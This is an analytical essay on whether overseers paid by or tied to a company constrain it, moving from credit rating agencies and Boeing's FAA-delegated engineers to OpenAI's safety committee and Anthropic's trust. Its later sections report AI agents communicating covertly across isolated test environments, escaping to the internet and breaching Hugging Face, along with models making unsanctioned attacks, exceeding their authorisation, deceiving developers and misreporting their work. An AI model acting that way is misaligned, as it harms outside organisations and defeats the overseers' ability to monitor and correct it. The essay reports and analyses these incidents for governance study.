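Credit rating agencies offer a non-randomized test of how payment affects reviewers, because they changed who paid them on known dates. An agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and a better grade lets the borrower pay less interest. The agencies used to charge the investors who read the grades. Moody's began charging borrowers instead in 1970, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974.

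*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging borrowers too, its ratings rose until the two agencies' ratings no longer differed. A stronger economy can't explain why the gap closed, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too.

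S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring higher fees, or whose borrowers had weaker credit and so more to gain from a better grade. This is what we would expect from a reviewer that favored its paying clients.

In their 2011 summary, covering bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, the economists estimated a modest average rise of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. This lowered the borrower's interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, saving about $51,000 a year in 1974.

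Another plausible explanation is that ratings rose because the agencies knew more. A borrower that pays an agency may also show it confidential figures, and borrowers with good news have the most reason to do so. Some evidence supports this, since after the switch the agencies that charged borrowers became better at predicting defaults relative to those that charged investors. This resembles the argument for friendly boards and has the same weakness, because an agency can be both better informed and too lenient with its clients.

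Evidence from more recent decades leans towards bias. According to a summary in the Review of Finance, rating agencies' mistakes followed their revenue, and they rated each kind of security most generously when it earned them the most. In 2005 they earned 2.5 times as much from structured finance (securities built from pools of loans) as from corporate bonds. By 2009 they earned more from corporate bonds.

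Ratings could still be biased if investors paid for them again. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants' ratings leaned towards the positions of the investors who were paying. Presumably an investor who owns a bond wants a high rating, while one who hopes to buy it cheaply wants a low one. The bias was smaller when the rated company had sophisticated investors to scrutinise the rating.

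A rating agency can also be tied to the companies it rates through its shareholders. Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5% of Moody's between 2001 and 2010. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's rated the bonds of companies in which these two shareholders had important investments more favourably than S&P did. Changing who pays for ratings would not have removed this tie.

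Payment by the client seems to have done far more damage in Gujarat than in the bond market. Reputation may explain some of the difference. Investors know the few rating agencies by name, and a default exposes a bad rating. In Gujarat, dozens of small audit firms competed for the factories' business, and nobody re-checked their work before the experiment. Even in Gujarat, some evidence suggests that firms known for accuracy could charge more. But Duflo and colleagues point out that American rating agencies and accountants also had reputations, which did not keep their reports reliable without a regulator.

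### Boeing's engineers and the FAA

The Gujarat auditors were separate firms that could, in principle, drop a client, whereas a Boeing engineer who approves a design for the government is employed only by Boeing.

Every new American airliner design needs approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). For more than 50 years the FAA has let qualified people in the industry do part of this work for it, and regulators in other countries do the same. During the approval of the 737 MAX, before its two fatal crashes, Boeing had about 1,500 of these people, whom it called authorized representatives. Boeing paid and supervised them, but when they signed something off they were supposed to decide as the FAA would.

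The process works roughly like this:

1. The FAA and the manufacturer draw up a plan of what the manufacturer must prove. The FAA decides which findings to make itself, and is supposed to keep anything new or critical to safety.
2. For a delegated task, the manufacturer's engineers show that the design meets the rule, and a representative at the same company confirms it.
3. The FAA reviews a selection of the representatives' work according to risk, and issues the certificate if the design meets the minimum standards.

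The representatives act as an approval gate inside the company, and the FAA can decide how many decisions pass through it. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that the FAA delegated 28 of 87 tasks on the MAX to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had between 42 and 45 staff, about 24 of them engineers, or one engineer for every 60 or so representatives. It could assign two technical staff to each of Boeing's aircraft programmes.

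The FAA once appointed the representatives individually, and each dealt with a contact at the agency. Under a programme it created in 2005 and fully introduced in 2009, it authorised Boeing as a whole, which then appointed its own representatives with little FAA involvement. From then on, Boeing's managers passed technical concerns to the FAA. The change was partly meant to reduce the number of questions reaching the agency's specialists.

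A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both arrangements told *The Seattle Times* that the earlier representatives knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that "that check is no longer there". Boeing paid its engineers under both arrangements, so if this engineer is right, the check weakened because of who appointed the representatives and whom they answered to. But this is one person's memory, and the investigators had no error rates from the two periods to compare.

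### What the representatives knew about MCAS

The new feature at the centre of both crashes was MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. It relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so a faulty sensor could set it off again and again. The House committee's staff describe several occasions when Boeing's representatives knew something relevant and the FAA did not hear it from them:

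- In 2013 a representative approved a plan to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an older system. A Boeing record noted that calling it a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact".
- In 2016 a representative asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, after a test pilot had trouble. Boeing made small adjustments and concluded that there was "no real requirement violation".
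- Another representative asked what false sensor data would do to MCAS. Colleagues explained the concern away.
- Several representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. The rules did not specifically require them to tell the FAA.

Boeing disputed the first item. Its lawyer wrote in September 2020 that the team had agreed to keep using the name MCAS. The committee's staff replied that the same record limited the name to internal use.

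The people closest to the design found some of the weaknesses, as defenders of close overseers would predict, and at least two of them raised concerns before the aircraft flew any passengers. But they raised these concerns with colleagues who wanted the programme to finish on time, and if a colleague had an answer, the matter ended there. The approval went ahead unless the representative took the unusual step of going outside Boeing.

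Written rules help audit committee members object, but at Boeing they had the opposite effect. Reviewers took the absence of a violation as a reason to stop asking questions, even though the danger came from assumptions about pilots that the requirements did not test.

The investigators obtained some 600,000 pages of documents and already knew which feature had failed, so they could look for every early warning about it. They did not count how often a representative's objection had led Boeing to fix a design before anyone outside heard of it. Such successes would rarely appear in a report on two crashes. The investigation is therefore much better evidence that the gate failed on MCAS than that it usually fails.

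### Pressure on the representatives

Boeing surveyed its representatives about pressure in November 2016, while the MAX was going through approval. More than 520 answered, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Thirty-nine per cent, about 200 people, said they had perceived undue pressure, and four-fifths of those had experienced it more than once. Twenty-nine per cent worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. In their comments, respondents blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of having two roles.

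Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive, told the committee in 2019 that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. That knowledge doesn't help much if people fear the consequences of reporting. Boeing's chief engineer, John Hamilton, said that the company trained its managers on the subject and that the FAA had audited its response and agreed with it.

Judging by the published results, the survey did not cover whether anyone had approved something unsafe because of the pressure, so the 39% would include engineers who felt pressed and still refused. There is no similar survey of other manufacturers or of representatives under the older system. Claims Journal (2020) reports that in June 2019 and March 2020 the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure.

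In 2015 the FAA settled a series of cases against Boeing for $12 million, after finding that Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency were representing the company. The agreement required the two people in charge of these employees to stop advocating for the company. The survey that found 39% under pressure came less than a year after the agreement took effect.

Moving the work to government employees might not remove the pressure. In a survey that the FAA commissioned of its own safety staff, 56% of those in aircraft certification thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff replied, and dissatisfied staff may have been more likely to do so. One respondent said that companies "just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want". The House committee's staff found cases in which senior FAA managers sided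 with Boeing against their own specialists, including one about protecting the 787 from lightning. Boeing didn't pay these specialists, but their managers still overruled them, much as Unilever overruled the Ben & Jerry's board.

### What the 2020 law changed

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but changed its terms:

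- The FAA must approve each person whom a manufacturer selects to act for it.
- These people can speak directly to FAA specialists, and the agency gives them advisers of its own.
- A supervisor at an airliner manufacturer who pressures or obstructs them breaks the law and can face a fine.
- The manufacturer must tell the FAA about any system that can move important flight controls without a command from the crew.
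- Except for routine tasks, the FAA can't delegate a finding until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will react.

Several of these provisions address particular failures on the MAX. The FAA would now expect Boeing to disclose a system like MCAS, and the ten-second test when the FAA reviewed the assumptions about pilots. The Act also gives the representatives some protection, but Boeing still employs them, sets their salaries and decides on their promotion.

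An expert panel that the Act created reported in February 2024, a few weeks after the door plug accident. It found that Boeing had reorganised its representatives, leaving managers fewer opportunities to interfere. But managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide whom the company furloughs first, which the Act had left under the company's control.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed about $3.1 million in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to sign off a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, although the representative had found that the aircraft did not meet the standards. By that account, the representative objected and the agency found out, but the employee still applied the pressure three years after it became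 illegal. The proposed fines were also small for a company that sells airliners for tens of millions of dollars each.

Meanwhile, the FAA was giving Boeing back some of its authority. The FAA must ensure that each finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly before it receives an airworthiness certificate. The agency had stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In mid-2025 it renewed Boeing's general authorisation for three years. From 29 September it again let Boeing issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with the company and the FAA taking alternate weeks.

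### The case for delegation

The people who know most about a new aircraft are usually the ones building it. An FAA engineer who joins the review late and covers several subjects would need months to learn what Boeing's specialists already know. The agency would also have to hire hundreds of these engineers in competition with the companies it regulates. Meanwhile, airlines would wait for aircraft that may be safer than the ones they are flying.

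Defenders can also cite the strong safety record of American airlines, which had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when manufacturers approved most of their own certification work. In 2018, four manufacturers approved about 94% of theirs. But the death count excludes foreign airlines flying American aircraft, so it leaves out the 346 people who died on MAX flights operated by Indonesian and Ethiopian carriers. The record also depends on pilots, maintenance and air traffic control, which delegation doesn't cover.

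Whether delegating review to the company catches more flaws depends on how often its reviewers act on what they find. Suppose, for illustration, that a design has 100 flaws. The company's own reviewers would spot 80 of them, and FAA engineers working alone would spot 40. If the company's reviewers act on everything they spot, delegation catches twice as many flaws. If they act on fewer than half, because they fear for their jobs or accept a colleague's reassurance, the less expert FAA engineers catch more.

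The company's reviewers and the FAA's engineers could also work together. Suppose the reviewers pass on half of the flaws they spot, so that 40 reach the FAA, and the agency's engineers independently find 40. If the two sets overlap only by chance, the FAA learns of 64 flaws, more than it would from either group alone. This works only if the FAA keeps enough engineers to do its share. If it delegates the work and then loses the staff who understand it, it learns of only the 40 flaws that the company chooses to pass on.

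In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX, unions representing the agency's engineers warned that it was shifting its effort from examining designs in advance to auditing them afterwards, when it was unlikely to catch an unsafe feature. The unions had an interest in protecting their members' jobs, but government auditors had raised similar doubts in 2015. They found that the FAA's checks on delegated work often turned up paperwork errors instead of problems that could endanger an aircraft.

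### Testing the terms

What nobody has measured is how often company reviewers and government reviewers get the same kind of finding wrong. The FAA could find out with a lottery. It would take the findings that it considers suitable for delegation and assign each at random to one of three reviewers:

- a company representative on today's terms;
- a company representative whose salary and promotion the company can't influence;
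- an FAA engineer.

Specialists who don't know which reviewer handled each finding would then re-examine a sample of the findings, and the FAA would record how long each review took.

If FAA engineers, protected representatives and ordinary representatives all made equally few mistakes, the fear of biased representatives would be misplaced, at least for this kind of work. If protected representatives did better than ordinary ones, the company's control over pay and promotion would be part of the problem. If the FAA's engineers made the most mistakes, expertise would matter more than independence, and taking work away from the company could make aircraft less safe.

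The test would have to be large, because serious errors are presumably rare. If one group got 2% of its findings wrong and another 4%, researchers would need to re-examine about 1,100 findings from each to be reasonably confident of detecting the difference. They would probably have to combine data from several manufacturers and years. They would also need to log every concern a representative raised inside the company, since the MCAS warnings might have passed as correct findings under the rules.

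The alternating weeks of Boeing and FAA inspection that began in September 2025 offer a rough way to start answering the simpler question about finished aircraft. Airlines and inspectors could compare defects found after delivery in aircraft from Boeing's weeks with those from the FAA's weeks. But Boeing knows the schedule in advance and could hold a troublesome aircraft until one of its own weeks. Choosing the weeks by coin toss, and announcing the result only once an aircraft is ready for inspection, would prevent this at almost no cost.

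## Oversight bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic

Boeing's representatives depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have each given some control to people who don't work for them. A committee at OpenAI can stop the company from releasing a model, and a trust at Anthropic can replace most of the company's directors. On paper, both have more power than the Ben & Jerry's board had. It is harder to know whether either body will use that power when a refusal is expensive for the company.

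Holding back a new model can be very expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $567 million. It has also committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about $90 billion a year, while annual revenue at the third-quarter rate is about $68 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic can't cancel most of its cloud contracts. If holding back a new model for a month cost a tenth of that month's revenue, Anthropic would lose about $570 million while its computing bills stayed the same, which would double the quarter's loss.

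### How OpenAI's committee got its powers

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, six months after its board dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman was one of the committee's four members, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI also announced that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's safety concerns.

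The committee's present position dates from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by advocates who consider the restructuring a major loss for the public, goes through them one by one. These matter most for oversight:

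- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, which appoints the company's directors and can remove them. It can require safeguards, including a halt to a model's release.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity. They must ignore stockholders' financial interests.
- The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board but may observe the company's board meetings.
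- Within a year, at least one more director had to sit only on the nonprofit's board.
- The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge.

These terms combine a power to refuse with a legal instruction to disregard money, which is more than most safety committees have. Their weak point is that the two boards have almost the same members, and the nonprofit's veto does little to constrain the company if the same directors vote on both sides. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who was not also a director of the company, so everyone else on his committee sat on both boards.

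Some of those directors have other reasons to want new models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are large enough customers that OpenAI features them on its website. Altman is the only director who is an employee, so most of the directors could probably pass a narrow test of formal independence. OpenAI has not published the standard it uses to judge independence.

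The nonprofit also has a stake worth almost $200 billion in the company it oversees. The directors don't receive that money, but it funds the nonprofit's grants. If a long delay cut the company's value by 5%, the nonprofit would lose about $10 billion, ten times the minimum it planned in March 2026 to spend over the next year. The mission-only rule requires directors to ignore stockholders' interests, but a director could sincerely believe that more money for curing diseases serves the mission.

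The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although it has hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that the nonprofit was "a grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may have been speaking loosely. But if the committee has no staff of its own, it has to rely on the people who built a model for information about it.

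### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its founders added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes as an independent body of five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The company wanted to give its directors reason to balance stockholders' interests against the public's in decisions with consequences far beyond Anthropic.

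The trust holds Class T stock, which pays nothing and can't be used to vote on most matters but lets the trustees choose directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock market listing, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested, so they don't have the stake that OpenAI's nonprofit has, though they may still have fees or seats to lose.

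The trustees receive the company's reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before a release, but unlike OpenAI's committee, they have no power to approve or reject it. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they also cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. To stop a launch that he insisted on, they would have to replace directors and hope that the new ones overruled him. That would take time, and it would probably become public before it worked.

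Anthropic has presented this as an advantage. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that after OpenAI's crisis in 2023, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there, and he said it couldn't. His answer would reassure investors, but not someone hoping that the trust could act quickly in an emergency.

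The public has no obvious way to make the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust do their job. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries who could sue if the trustees neglected them. The company can enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. At OpenAI, by contrast, two attorneys general can act for the public.

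### A majority that came late

The trustees have been slow to use their main power. From November 2024 they could elect three of Anthropic's five directors. About 17 months later, on 14 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, had joined the board, giving the trustees' appointees a majority. One of those appointees, Jay Kreps, stepped down on 22 May, which left them with three of six seats, by the count of the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston.

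Even the April majority was hard for outsiders to check. Kingston first thought it included Chris Liddell, a former White House official, but later thought Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister. If so, one of the trust's seats belonged to someone the trust was supposed to help oversee.

The trust itself was short of trustees. Kingston found only three: Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, a foreign policy specialist; and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. The list did not include the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose appointment Anthropic had announced. None of the three specialized in the risk that people lose control of AI systems, although Bernanke had endorsed a book warning of it. The trust had such a specialist until April 2024, when Paul Christiano left.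 He researches AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

Under the prospectus, a single Class F share will carry 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. The seven co-founders will decide by majority how to cast those votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

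Daniela Amodei will also sit on the committee that nominates directors, which Nasdaq would normally require to be independent. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust elects most of its board, which makes it a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. So the trust arrangement, which is meant to keep executives in check, also lets an executive help choose directors.

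This may do little harm if the trustees pick candidates without the committee's advice. If they rely on its suggestions, the evidence from ordinary companies is discouraging. Boards at those companies became more willing to dismiss a failing chief executive once management lost its formal role in nominations, even where the board was already independent.

Anthropic's founders argue that they protect the mission from investors. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, and the company's prospectus warns that it may take decisions that conflict with its financial interests. If Ben & Jerry's founders had kept half the votes, Unilever could not have overridden them. But Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each Anthropic founder holds more than 240 million shares, including options. The fifth they have not pledged still gives them a large personal interest in the company's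 growth, and their votes do not protect the mission from the founders themselves.

### Who can overrule each body

Investors can dismiss Anthropic's trustees under the rule that Fried and Reiter called a kill switch, reportedly with 85% of the votes. That figure appeared as early as 2024 in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post by Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website AI Lab Watch. He obtained the certificate, the company's basic legal document, from the state of Delaware and quoted its terms for changing the trust's rights. Holders of 75% of the votes could approve a change until November 2025, when the threshold rose to 85%.

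The certificate also contained a second route, which required consent from separate groups of shareholders instead of 85% overall. From November 2025, it required the consent of holders of 75% of the founders' voting shares, half of the earliest preferred shares and 75% of the other voting preferred shares.

Either way, three-quarters of the board also had to agree. On a board of five that means four votes, so once the trust had elected three directors, at least two of its own appointees would have had to support weakening the trust. The trust was therefore harder to remove than the 85% figure alone implies.

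Before he read the certificate, Stein-Perlman had argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The thresholds later reassured him somewhat, but the separate trust agreement was still unpublished, and he thought it might give stockholders other ways to interfere.

The old threshold may no longer apply after the listing, which changes who holds the votes. If an 85% rule still applied and counted the founders' new share, outside investors could not reach it without the founders, and the founders would need about 70% of everyone else's votes. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees join them. Employees will get a special class of shares for voting on a few such questions, and their number of votes will depend mostly on how much stock they have pledged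 to charity.

On that reading, the power to overrule the trustees will pass from investors to the staff whose work the trustees oversee. Anthropic's staff would then have a formal vote, whereas OpenAI's staff got Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to leave.

OpenAI's committee answers to the nonprofit's board, which includes Altman and can presumably change the committee's membership. The attorneys general are the main protection against this. Their agreements require 21 days' notice before the nonprofit gives up control of the company or weakens its own voting rights. But Fried told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure made it hard to list its shares at a good price.

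| | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | The nonprofit's board, including the chief executive | The trustees elect their successors |
| Financial interest | The nonprofit owns almost $200 billion of company stock | Trustees have no stake in the company |
| What it can refuse | A model's release, and other safety decisions that OpenAI has not defined publicly | No release directly, but it can replace most directors |
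| Who can overrule it | The nonprofit's board, within limits that the attorneys general enforce | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Refusals on the public record | Two formal requests for delay | None |

### The requests for delay

Testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman on 12 May 2026, Kolter said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said his committee had also caused delays on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back.

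Kolter's sworn testimony is the best evidence that either body has constrained its company. It fits what board minutes show elsewhere, where directors mostly exert influence through questions and requests before a vote. But he didn't say publicly which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The absence of pushback may mean that managers respect the committee, or that the delays were short and convenient.

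### The Hugging Face breach

The next test of OpenAI's oversight came within weeks, while the company was evaluating how well unreleased models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran many agents (copies of a model working on tasks by themselves) in separate environments meant to isolate them from one another. On 12 May, agents began leaving messages for one another on an improvised message board. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI's staff noticed the traffic in May but did not understand what it meant.

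Not For Private Gain reconstructs what followed from OpenAI's own account and press reports:

- **27 June.** OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- **4 July.** The agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board.
- **7 July.** OpenAI resumed the cyber evaluations. The agents found another way to communicate and regained access to the internet.
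- **Later in July.** About 700 agents took part in a weekend-long attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

The monitors that OpenAI uses to read its models' written reasoning were not running on these evaluations.

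Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this while it was happening. If it didn't, its power to halt releases made no difference, because nobody had asked it to approve anything and the tests would continue unless someone intervened. If it did hear about the June warning or the July crash and let the tests resume, it passed up a chance to intervene. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but this oversight comes after the events.

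The breach also exposed a possible gap in the committee's powers. The committee can clearly stop a release, but the harm came from a decision to keep testing. The agreements give it a right of approval over company actions "relating to safety and security", and OpenAI has not said whether that covers running a dangerous evaluation. If it doesn't, the committee's power to stop releases would not prevent this kind of accident.

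Anthropic also had failures, disclosing in July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident more serious in scope and sophistication. It is no clearer what Anthropic's trustees knew about their company's failures, and when, than what Kolter's committee knew about OpenAI's.

### Christiano joins the committee

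On 9 September 2026, Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, announced that he was joining the OpenAI nonprofit's board and its Safety and Security Committee. He appears to be the second nonprofit-only director that the attorneys general had demanded, and his announcement came about seven weeks before the deadline.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of an irreversible catastrophe from such a loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He also asked people to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders could verify.

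A firm that wanted a silent committee would be unlikely to choose him. His public forecast also gives him a reason to object, because he would find it hard to explain why he had quietly approved a model that later caused a disaster. This makes him the kind of director the reputation view relies on. But he has only one vote on a committee whose other members, apart from Kolter, are also company directors. He also wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously his new colleagues took the issue, so he doesn't seem to expect conflict with them.

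### GPT-6 Astra goes out, and GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't

OpenAI faced a more expensive decision that month over GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship. Altman called it a "new capability level", and the company described it as the result of years of research. OpenAI had also rated the model's cyberattack capability critical, the highest rating in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding whether a model is safe to develop and release.

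The framework committed OpenAI to stop developing any model that reached this level. It listed no safeguards for such a model because OpenAI planned to write them before it needed them. In August, OpenAI slowed some training and promised to update the framework. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released Astra in September. Not For Private Gain criticizes OpenAI for improvising its safeguards at the moment it needed them.

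The framework also favours release because the committee's formal role comes after management's decision. In the April 2025 version, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and OpenAI's leaders decide. The committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. A member who thinks a model is unsafe must therefore persuade colleagues to overturn something that management has already approved. Kolter's mention of a final review suggests that in practice the committee looks at models before management approves them.

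Public accounts don't show who cleared Astra. It presumably went to the committee, which exists to review releases this risky. It is unknown whether members approved it readily, demanded changes or were divided. Approval would not prove that the committee is weak, because the new safeguards may have been good enough.

On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published results for Astra. In simulations, Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models and created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, which makes these results harder to interpret.

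The same day, OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, says the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", or in how it reported its work to users. The model had also scored badly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than its predecessors, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026).

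CBS News says OpenAI decided to delay the model and gives only Jain's explanation. Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, traces the decision to concerns that the company's researchers had raised. Jackson calls it "seemingly unilateral", but he means that no government was involved. None of the three credits the Safety and Security Committee. Management most likely held the model back because of its own staff's test results.

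The committee could have influenced the outcome even though the story doesn't mention it. Managers might have withdrawn the model because they expected the committee to refuse. Christiano had joined less than three weeks earlier, and if he made the committee stricter, a refusal would have been more likely. But managers would also have withdrawn the model if they agreed with their researchers, so the announcement doesn't show whether the committee affected the decision.

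### Cheap refusals and expensive ones

Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra hurt OpenAI. Its annual developer conference began the next day, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson also saw signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

Several things limited the damage to OpenAI, though. Customers could already use GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI had released two smaller models the week before. A spokesperson said that more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. OpenAI also planned to build later versions on the same base model, so most of its spending on training was not wasted. An assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done is also a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and business customers would have complained about both faults.

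This refusal cost OpenAI something, but probably much less than withholding GPT-6 Astra would have. It is weak evidence of how the company or its committee would act without a substitute to sell.

An invented example shows why the expensive cases matter. Suppose ten models fail their safety tests over several years. Delaying seven of them would cost $50 million each, and delaying the other three would cost $2 billion each. One committee refuses every model that fails, while another refuses only when the delay costs less than $100 million. The first makes ten refusals and the second makes seven, so both look strict to anyone who doesn't know how many models failed. The committees differ only on the three expensive models, which the second approves and which look like ordinary launches from outside.

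The pauses in training may have been a bigger sacrifice than the cancelled launch, because they set back every later model. OpenAI halted training of its most advanced models in the week before it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and said it would resume only once it was confident of having additional safeguards. This is better evidence than the cancelled launch that the company will make sacrifices for safety. It isn't evidence about the committee, because OpenAI announced the pause as its own decision too. The pause also came after OpenAI's agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, when continuing might have harmed the company in other ways.

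### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's clearest test concerned its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, which committed the company to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors did not. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. Mowshowitz finds the same position in the prospectus, where Anthropic is willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

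The argument may be right, but the change affects oversight directly. Under the old promise, a trustee who thought the safeguards inadequate could point to a written commitment to stop. Without it, someone has to persuade the company that stopping alone is worthwhile, which is harder than citing a rule.

The trust had a small formal role. Under Anthropic's procedure, the board approved changes to the policy after consulting the trustees, who had no veto. The trustees' appointees did not yet have a board majority either, since Anthropic announced one only in April. By Kingston's count, they probably held three of six seats in February, which would have let them block a decision by voting together but not impose one.

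Nothing public seems to show what the trustees advised. They may have agreed with the change, or disliked it and decided not to contest it. They next appointed Narasimhan, who has long experience of running a company whose products need safety approval and now sits on the board's safety and risk committee with Liddell. His appointment doesn't show what they thought of the pause. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

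### Records that would settle it

Both companies hold documents that could show whether their overseers change decisions. At OpenAI, the useful ones are:

- The board resolution and the contract that define the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish these.
- For each of the two formal delays, the model, the planned release date, the length of the delay and what management expected it to cost.
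- Everything the committee received about the agents' message board and the server crash, with dates.
- Management's proposal for releasing GPT-6 Astra, the safeguards it contained before and after the committee's review, and any dissent.
- The date on which the committee first discussed GPT-6.1 Astra, and whether management still planned to release it then.

The 2025 agreements require OpenAI to publish an annual report on its mission, which is an obvious place for most of this information. OpenAI could leave out technical details that would help attackers.

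At Anthropic, the equivalent records are the trustees' advice on the February change, any objections they raised to a model after reading the reports on it, and their reasons for leaving seats empty. The certificate in force after the listing will show how many votes it takes to overrule them.

The GPT-6.1 Astra dates would be especially useful. If managers still wanted to launch when the committee objected, a body made up mostly of the company's own directors stopped a release the day before the company's biggest event of the year. If the committee heard only after Jain's team had decided, the staff stopped the release. For Anthropic, the most useful document would be a letter from the trustees opposing the February change, because it would show that they had disagreed about something expensive and lost.

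## Which design changes make a check bind

Better records would show whether the overseers at OpenAI and Anthropic change anything. Making them more effective would mean changing who holds the veto, who fills the seats, or what happens when nobody acts. Researchers have tested a few such changes on hundreds of companies, but most of what AI companies and legislators now propose has not been tested this way.

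### Give the veto to the people who lose

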